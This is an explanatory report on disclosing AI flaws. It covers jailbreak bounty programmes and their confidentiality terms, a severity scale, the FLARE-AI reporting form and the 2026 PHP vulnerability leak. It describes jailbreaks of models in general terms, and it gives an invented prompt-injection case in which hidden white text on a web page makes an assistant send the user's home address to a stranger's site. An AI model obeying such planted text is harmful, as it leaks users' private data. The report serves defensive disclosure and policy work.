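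Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). It sets the amount using an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants get free access to a version of the model with the same safeguards as the company's latest one. An earlier Anthropic programme paid up to $15,000.

The confidentiality terms are strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under the NDA. Anthropic allows participants to disclose that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need its express consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes.

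OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical software flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and an exceptional flaw can earn $100,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but half as much as for an exceptional one.

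### Cyber jailbreaks and the severity scale

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open, and it came out of a dispute with the US government. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

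Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. It also complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

Anthropic opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, describe its terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Anyone may report without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers about the same jailbreak. The programme pays nothing, so a finder who wants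 both a reward and the freedom to publish can't get them from the same channel.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
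- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum determines a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they stop and assign level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found Log4Shell before anyone else could, but a jailbreak that leads a model to find it today gets level 0, because every security scanner already detects it.

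One of the scale's four scores measures how easily attackers can get the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps secret can get zero. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond but works badly for comparing developers, because a company that kept every finding secret would show lower severity than one that let finders publish the same jailbreaks. Anyone who publishes statistics based on the scale should report the other three scores separately.

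According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released the first version of a common framework. This framework, too, measures attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't replace the private rubrics of the biology bounties.

### What the other developers accept

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. The table combines the companies' published terms with the account by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

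| Channel | Scope | Pay | Who grades | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 onward | $50,000, less for partial success | OpenAI | No findings, under the NDA |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Anthropic, with a private rubric | Only that the programme exists and that they take part |
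| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | Findings, once the timing is agreed |
| Google | Jailbreaks excluded; feedback buttons in the product | None | No stated process | No stated terms |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | None | No stated process | No stated terms |
| SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded; a separate e-mail address | None | No stated process | No stated terms |

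Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It points users to the product's feedback buttons instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper had also written to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

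Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 undermines Google's argument. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also stops harmless coding requests more often. A developer can evidently fix a particular jailbreak quickly. Google is right that nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks in general, but the same is true of software bugs, and Google accepts reports of those.

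The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A company can evidently refuse jailbreak reports and still get the same grade as rivals that accept them, so the grades are a poor guide for someone with a jailbreak to report.

### Whether the confidentiality terms go too far

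Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the biology bounties leave finders to choose between staying silent permanently and publishing on social media. They want terms closer to those of ordinary software disclosure, where the embargo ends after a few months. They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

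The developers' bounty pages require secrecy without defending it in any detail. The main argument for it is that nobody can take back a jailbreak once other people have copied it. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic adds that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software vulnerabilities, and its severity scale rates a public technique as more dangerous than a secret one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this and agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix would be unsafe.

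The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after the fix. A repaired jailbreak may work again with different wording, or on another company's model, which is a good reason to keep the exact prompts secret for a long time. It doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Because the prompts would stay secret, the argument that a jailbreak can't be recalled once published doesn't apply to their proposal.

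Anthropic has already relaxed similar rules in its cyber programme and in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reports that Glasswing partners may now share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber risks than biological ones. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the risks also differ. Software companies can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there may be no defence against a pathogen. This difference is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it isn't a reason to withhold the number of successful jailbreaks.

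The complaint that rival developers stay uninformed is only partly proven. Anthropic's biology terms, read literally, stop a finder from telling OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models unless Anthropic consents. In its software bounty, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The companies can still inform each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement, which would show whether warnings reach other developers.

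Anyone can report a jailbreak to the e-mail address on Anthropic's software bounty page, and OpenAI runs a separate safety bounty. The claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a biological jailbreak safely is therefore overstated. However, the legal position of someone who uses Anthropic's address is uncertain, because the company's safe harbor belongs to a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope.

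Their point about grading is plausible but hard to check. A developer that boasts of strong safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak, and Gleave reports that companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because they can't see the rubrics. Both authors test models themselves, so they know the process well but also stand to gain from more credit for testers. They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence of this, and SpaceXAI might have been silent only because nobody was reading the inbox.

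### A clearing house for jailbreaks

A hypothetical microbiologist finds one technique that defeats the biology safeguards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. To report it to all four today, she would apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties and sign an NDA for each, though entering the second bounty might breach the first NDA. She would use a feedback button for Google and email SpaceXAI.

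Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to which a tester would report a jailbreak once. Its staff would verify the tester's identity, grade the jailbreak against a shared rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix it. After that, the tester could publish with credit, and the clearing house would pay the tester a bounty from money the developers had contributed. The clearing house would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long each developer took to fix them.

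CERT/CC already does similar work for software, and the shared reporting form FLARE-AI can pass reports to it. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 established a government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Because the clearing house covers cybersecurity, it probably would not handle the microbiologist's report.

A clearing house would have its own problems. A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and the breach of DIVD in September 2026 showed that even an organisation of security specialists can lose data. Staff could reduce this risk by passing the prompts to the developers and keeping only the scores and dates. Identity checks would shut out the anonymous reporters whom CERT/CC accepts. An open channel would attract poor reports, which led the open-source project curl to end its bug bounty. If developers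 paid for the clearing house, they could threaten to withdraw funding when its statistics embarrassed them.

A clearing house would also have to decide which developers to include. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, found jailbreaks in two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and e-mailed the company on 27 July 2026 and again about a week later. Moonshot later opened an internal review. A clearing house that notified only American companies would not help such finders. An embargo would achieve less for downloadable models because old copies stay in circulation.

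Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for changes that developers could make before any clearing house exists, including narrower NDAs, channels that stay open all year, regular exchange of jailbreak data between companies, and public rubrics with an appeal to an independent expert. A public biology rubric would need care, since it could show an attacker which answers are worth having. Changing the NDAs would be easier. Anthropic could start with the terms of its own cyber programme and add a clause that keeps the prompts and the model's answers secret.

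## FLARE-AI, a shared form for reporting AI flaws

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source web form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The finder fills it in once and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, Hugging Face and other institutions released it as a demo on 1 July 2026. The form does less than the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks, because the recipients still have to check the report, grade it and negotiate a publication date themselves.

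### The proposals behind the form

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A recruitment model that marks down older applicants harms none of the three, so it falls outside the CVE catalogue however many people it affects. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) proposed a separate process for such cases, called coordinated flaw disclosure.

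Cattell and Ghosh had to decide what counts as a flaw in a product that everyone expects to make mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one unwanted e-mail in the inbox, and even thousands may only call for fresh training data. But a simple trick that gets any message past the filter is worth reporting. Other failures are unacceptable even once. For flaws between these extremes, a report needs statistics, which either side can abuse. A finder can pick a few damning answers from a system that works well, and a vendor can dismiss a real bias by saying its error rate is normal, a claim outsiders can't check. Cattell and Ghosh wanted developers to state in advance what a model is for, in a document called a model card. They also wanted an adjudication process to decide which reports were valid.

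Volunteers tried this out in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention. In an exercise called Generative Red Team 2, they received detailed model cards and wrote up their findings as statistically valid reports on a dedicated platform. An independent panel settled disputes. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that hundreds of people took part. Longpre and colleagues conclude that structured testing by outsiders can work on this scale. But the organisers supplied the model cards, the platform and the judges. Someone testing a chatbot at home usually has none of these, so the exercise is weaker evidence of what volunteers will do without support.

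A workshop on outside evaluation the same year led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. It recommended three practices from software security: outsiders should file flaw reports, developers should run programmes that can coordinate disclosure of flaws shared by many models, and developers should give testers legal protection. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the authors also drafted a standard report form and called for a central body to coordinate disclosure. FLARE-AI turns the form into working software but is not the central body.

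### Twelve systems, twelve sets of questions

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. In the table, "Shares reports" means the organisation has a process for passing reports to others.

| System | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
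| Google's AI reward programme | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
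| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | Any | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | Any | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is already becoming outdated. Longpre and colleagues viewed Anthropic's form in July 2025, so the Anthropic row probably describes the disclosure programme that the company closed in May 2026. The OECD's entry is a framework that some governments use internally, and it has no public form.

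Longpre and colleagues identify five design problems. People who find flaws often don't know that a reporting channel exists, can't tell what it accepts, and face different questions on every form. Recipients seldom pass reports on, and almost no form warns about material that is illegal to possess.

The confusion over scope affects experienced people too. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more did not know that CERT/CC would take a report.

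Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight have a sharing process, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, a question that coordinators regard as critical.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine employees of AI developers and four people from coordinating bodies. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and an optional longer path of up to 30.

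Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the exact model and a box for explaining each uploaded file. Academics pointed out that flattery by a chatbot may be trivial for one user but serious across millions, so the form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. These sessions improved the form's wording and layout, but they did not measure whether developers fix flaws sooner when reports use it, which Longpre and colleagues leave to later research.

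### Filling in the form

The form has eight steps. In the first, the finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process. The other two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to, and they appear to match the types as follows.

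| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No malicious use is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The finder doesn't need to know these terms, and the later steps show only the questions relevant to that type of report. The answers to the sorting questions are not always obvious. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, a researcher recovers part of OpenAI's older models by exploiting features of the company's API. The sample records that harm has occurred, although the discovery came from a test. Another finder might reasonably have answered no and produced a different type of report.

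In the second step, the finder identifies the affected system and can add contact details. The next steps cover the kinds of harm, a description, the policies the behaviour may break, the people affected, evidence and any plan to publish. An early version put the harm categories at the end. The team moved them ahead of the description because choosing a category first helps people decide what to write.

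In the eighth step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The report comes as JSON or JSON-LD, text formats that label each piece of information so software can read it. JSON-LD also links related items, such as a model and the company that developed it. A developer's system can therefore pick out the model, version and severity without an employee retyping them, and CERT/CC or AVID can convert the same report into its own layout.

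The software suggests recipients based on the finder's answers. Naming a model adds its developer to the list. A security vulnerability adds CERT/CC, and harm that has already occurred adds the incident databases. The finder can remove any of them or send nothing. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers, so someone who broke into them would not find a collection of unfixed flaws, though recipients still have to protect their own copies.

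A report sent to CERT/CC arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and the AI response team review the report there and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public note.

The finder records when she intends to publish, but the form doesn't recommend how long to wait. A single rule for every flaw would be a mistake. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies the customs of software security only to flaws that are reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious people could soon use to cause harm, and that have a feasible, specific technical fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify, but most faults in a model's behaviour go into a separate category.

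FLARE-AI's opening questions cover malicious use but not whether a fix exists. Knowing that would help recipients set an embargo. Secrecy about the biased recruitment model, for instance, withholds nothing useful from attackers and leaves applicants unaware that they may have been rejected unfairly.

### One flaw, four developers

In an invented case, a researcher hides an instruction in white text on a web page. When an AI assistant summarises the page, it sends the user's home address to a stranger's website. She tries the trick 50 times on each of four assistants, made by the developers Elm, Fir, Juniper and Larch. It works 20 times on Elm's assistant, 11 on Fir's, six on Juniper's and twice on Larch's.

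If she reports to each company separately, she has to find four channels. Elm has two inboxes and doesn't explain which to use. Fir has a form with 20 fields. Juniper's bounty excludes the problem, and Larch gives only an e-mail address. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At that rate, her four reports would take about two hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. She then has to negotiate a publication date with each company. If Elm repairs its assistant in two weeks and describes the trick in public, users of the other three are exposed. If she gives up after writing to Elm, the others may never hear of it.

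With FLARE-AI, she writes one report. She answers that no harm has occurred but that a malicious person could use the flaw, which makes it a vulnerability. She selects the four assistants, attaches the web page and adds CERT/CC to the recipients. If this takes an hour, she saves an hour and 40 minutes. The greater benefit is that the four developers and CERT/CC have the same facts on the same day, so CERT/CC can bring the developers into one case and agree on one disclosure date with them.

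The sample report has a single entry for how common the flaw is, and "uncommon" would describe Larch's 4% better than Elm's 40%. So she should give all four rates in her description, to let Larch's analysts know how many attempts they may need to reproduce the flaw. She should also check the terms of any bounty she has joined, since a confidentiality clause at Fir could forbid her from telling the other three.

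Companies other than the four developers may be affected. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on its own website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. The researcher can't know every company that has built on Larch's model, so Larch or CERT/CC would have to warn them. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through such supply chains as a subject for future development.

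In the demo, she would also have to send the report to some recipients herself. Zhu and colleagues explain that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly so far. For the rest, the form produces a list of suggested recipients and a file she can send them.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Image and video generators sometimes produce sexual images of children. A tester would normally attach the output as proof, but possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on them. Google directs researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

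A finder who tells FLARE-AI that a report involves such material can't submit it through the form, which directs her to specialised authorities instead. The form also gives these directions if she later chooses certain harm categories, such as harm to children, because people may describe the same problem in different ways.

Child-safety organisations had suggested a second route. The finder would send the evidence to a body such as NCMEC, the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. She could then file a separate report with FLARE-AI that named the model and the type of risk, with no images, no prompts and perhaps no free text. The team blocked these reports entirely, which is the safest way to keep illegal images out of the form, but developers and incident databases then don't learn through FLARE-AI that a particular model has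 the flaw. The second route would be better if lawyers in the relevant countries confirmed that such a report was safe to send.

The tester's first problem is that the image may already be on her computer when she starts to report it, and no form can solve that. A developer's safe harbor doesn't solve it either, because a company's promise not to sue her doesn't exempt her from criminal law.

### The cost of easy reporting

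FLARE-AI saves finders work but could shift some of it to the people who receive the reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such schemes have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious.

Apple has already had this problem with ordinary software. It limited how many bug reports each researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period because poor AI-written reports were clogging its review process, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which cites the Financial Times. The Italian start-up Bynario then used ChatGPT to help find a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it. Apple later contacted the company.

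Sending every report to several recipients multiplies the work of reading them. Suppose 500 people each send a report to five developers and a coordinator, and 400 of the reports are worthless. The six recipients would have 3,000 reports to read. If the coordinator received all 500 first and forwarded only the good ones, the total would fall to 1,000, with 500 read by the coordinator and 100 by each developer. But this arrangement would delay urgent warnings, and it depends on a body like CERT/CC, which already turns away some valid reports for lack of time. A sensible compromise would send reports of active harm to everyone at once and let a coordinator check the rest.

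FLARE-AI's design makes filtering reports harder in two ways. Steps to reproduce a flaw are optional, so a report can be complete without the information an analyst most needs. FLARE-AI also keeps no reports, so it can't compare a new one with earlier ones. Security researchers had warned the team about duplicates that differ only in a few words of the prompt, and suggested detecting them with software that recognises similar meaning. Currently, each recipient would have to run such software itself.

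### Whether developers act

FLARE-AI relies on voluntary cooperation, and developers have no duty to answer the reports they receive through it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in the consultation, which suggests some interest, but advising on a form takes much less work than fixing the flaws reported through it.

Publishing how long each developer takes to fix a flaw would put some pressure on slow ones, as Project Zero's figures do for software. Someone would have to record when each developer received the report, confirmed the flaw and released a fix. FLARE-AI's technical plan includes status updates from recipients to finders and coordinators, but FLARE-AI stores nothing, so it can't turn those updates into statistics. CERT/CC or an incident database would be a better place to keep the record.

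It would also have to define what counts as a fix. The trick in the example worked only 4% of the time to begin with, so if the researcher retested an unchanged assistant 50 times, it would fail every time in 13% of such tests (0.96⁵⁰), and she could wrongly report that Larch had repaired the flaw. Seeing no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to almost 6%, at 95% confidence. A fair comparison of developers would need the same test, with enough attempts, before and after every repair.

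Chowdhury's other concern was that reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. A bill before the US Congress could provide such backing. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act on 18 June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. It would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to support voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have NIST develop common definitions and a national database, which a university or research institution could maintain.

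The revised text defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as FLARE-AI and adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm. This would help get faults such as bias into the database. But the text doesn't require developers to reply to reports or repair anything, and NIST would have three years to tell Congress how the programme was working. The text is also vague about volunteers. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a programme for developers to disclose flaws in their own models. The revised text also mentions universities, non-profits and civil society groups, but not individuals who report on their own. Congress could fix that by stating that anyone may report.

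### Use since the launch

There is little public evidence of how much people have used FLARE-AI. The launch post invited readers to file a first test report, but no count of reports, recipients or repaired flaws seems to have appeared by early October 2026. People may have used it anyway, since finders can download a report and send it themselves without leaving a trace.

Knight compares the site to Downdetector, which collects users' reports of websites that have stopped working so that anyone can see a failure as it happens. A visitor can learn less from FLARE-AI, which by default passes reports on without keeping them. Members of the public would have to look for them in the incident databases, and would find only those that finders chose to send there.

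The number of places to report AI flaws is still growing. FLARE-AI's resource page lists 15 systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Finders will have another form to fill in unless SAFE accepts FLARE-AI's reports, in which case they can select it as an additional recipient.

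## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the load on open-source maintainers

PHP is an open-source programming language that, by common estimates, runs about 70% of the world's websites, including Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. AI models helped to find the flaws, but no AI system had malfunctioned. The case matters for AI disclosure because coordinators such as CERT/CC, national response teams and open-source maintainers deal with both AI systems and ordinary software, and time they spend on one is time they can't spend on the other.

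### How the attack works

A PHP server runs several worker processes, each handling one web request after another. A setting caps the memory that a request may use. When a request reaches the cap, PHP stops its current work and jumps to its clean-up routine. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that this jump is dangerous if PHP is halfway through building a piece of data, such as a new list entry. The clean-up routine treats the half-built entry as finished and acts on leftover bytes. An attacker who controls the contents of the request can arrange those bytes to make PHP run the attacker's code.

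The second flaw occurs when PHP releases memory after a fatal error but keeps a reference to it, which the next request handled by the same worker may use. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) rates the risk highest where PHP runs inside the Apache web server. There, an attack can start before any of the website's own code runs, so writing that code carefully gave no protection.

### A fault known since 2024

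PHP's developers saw the first signs of the flaws in 2024, after the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. A developer working through the results noticed that running out of memory could leave bad data behind. Nobody had shown how to exploit this, and other problems looked more urgent. Each proposed repair also had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or forcing outside programmers to change their extensions. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), the team wanted a consensus but could not choose between the repairs, so the work stalled.

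The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, has since blamed a structural failure in its decision-making and resources, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts its staff at one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The security team now plans to decide by majority, and the foundation's leaders will join difficult cases earlier, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*.

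On 30 July 2026 Calif, a small American security company, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools. The foundation had requested the audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), so Calif had the permission that DIVD's volunteers lack when they scan strangers' servers. On 11 August Ryan Austin of Calif reported that the 2024 problem let an attacker run code, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security firm, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

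Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the first findings and an unreleased OpenAI model to build the attack, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*. But the security consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person decided where to look and started from the earlier bug. People had found the fault, and AI seems to have made it faster to turn it into a working attack.

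### Ten weeks of secrecy

Fixing the flaws was PHP's top priority from 11 August. OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, helped with research and testing. OpenAI and its partners also briefed CISA, two White House bodies and governments abroad, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Linux distributors received the patches in advance because most administrators get PHP from them and would otherwise have had to wait for them to prepare an update.

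The times in the table come mostly from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The attempt on Amazon's decoy server is in DT Next's *What Is PHP?*

| When (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report that the 2024 fault allows an attack |
| About 17 October | Someone tries the attack on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The flaws' two CVE numbers start to spread online |
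| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the fix and moves it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases repaired versions early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

The embargo held for 70 days and then collapsed in under 17 hours. One of the first leaks was a post on the forum Hacker News by a self-employed consultant using the name petecooper, who wanted to warn other PHP users and later apologised. He explains in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. The warning had passed through at least two people, and the embargo had not been passed on with it.

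His post gave no technical details. Calif's video didn't explain the attack either, but it showed that an attack worked, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. Chainguard's release was worse in one respect, because attackers could study the fix while everybody who got PHP elsewhere had to wait another six hours and 19 minutes for it.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he had seen enough evidence of attempted attacks to justify breaking the embargo, and called the standard of evidence a grey area, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. Later data from Amazon and Cloudflare support his claim that attacks were attempted. But he notified the other participants only after releasing the software. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if attacks began, so he could have taken his evidence to them and asked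 for an earlier release that protected everyone.

Neither man seems to have faced any formal penalty. The foundation's director said she was disappointed in Chainguard but hoped to rebuild trust. Early notice depends largely on such trust, and a maintainer's main sanction against someone who breaks it is to withhold notice next time. Withholding notice from a distributor would also hurt its customers.

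### The government sites that went offline

Administrators learned on 20 October that PHP had a serious problem, but had no fix until the next afternoon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, advised organisations to disconnect exposed applications from the internet if they could not patch immediately. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice.

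Many governments followed it. France closed local government websites, including that of the Paris police, and the Netherlands took down DigiD, the online identity service its residents use, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Dutch cyber security centre's own site also went down, as did the Australian site that carried the official guidance. Germany described its shutdowns as purely preventive, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). Britain took 32 services offline, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which repeats reporting by The Guardian.

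The shutdowns seem justified even though nobody had confirmed a successful attack by the afternoon of 22 October, because officials had to decide before anyone knew how long attackers would need. A day without a police website does relatively little harm. Closing DigiD was a harder decision because people need it to reach other services.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used the case to propose a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes five stages:

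1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need a head start get one. A distributor might adapt the fix for older versions, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
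5. After publication, the responders issue guidance and help operators install the fix.

Whether an organisation receives early notice depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision, and each participant learns only what its job requires.

Chainguard would easily have passed the first two parts of this test, and probably the third before October. Firewall makers would also have a strong claim, since some of their products contain PHP that customers can't repair themselves. Attackers later used the flaws against devices from Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. It is unclear whether either company had early notice.

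Leaving the decision to maintainers respects their authority over their project but adds to their work. In a project the size of PHP, they could have to judge hundreds of applicants while still writing the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could assess applicants in advance, under rules that apply to every project.

### The load on maintainers

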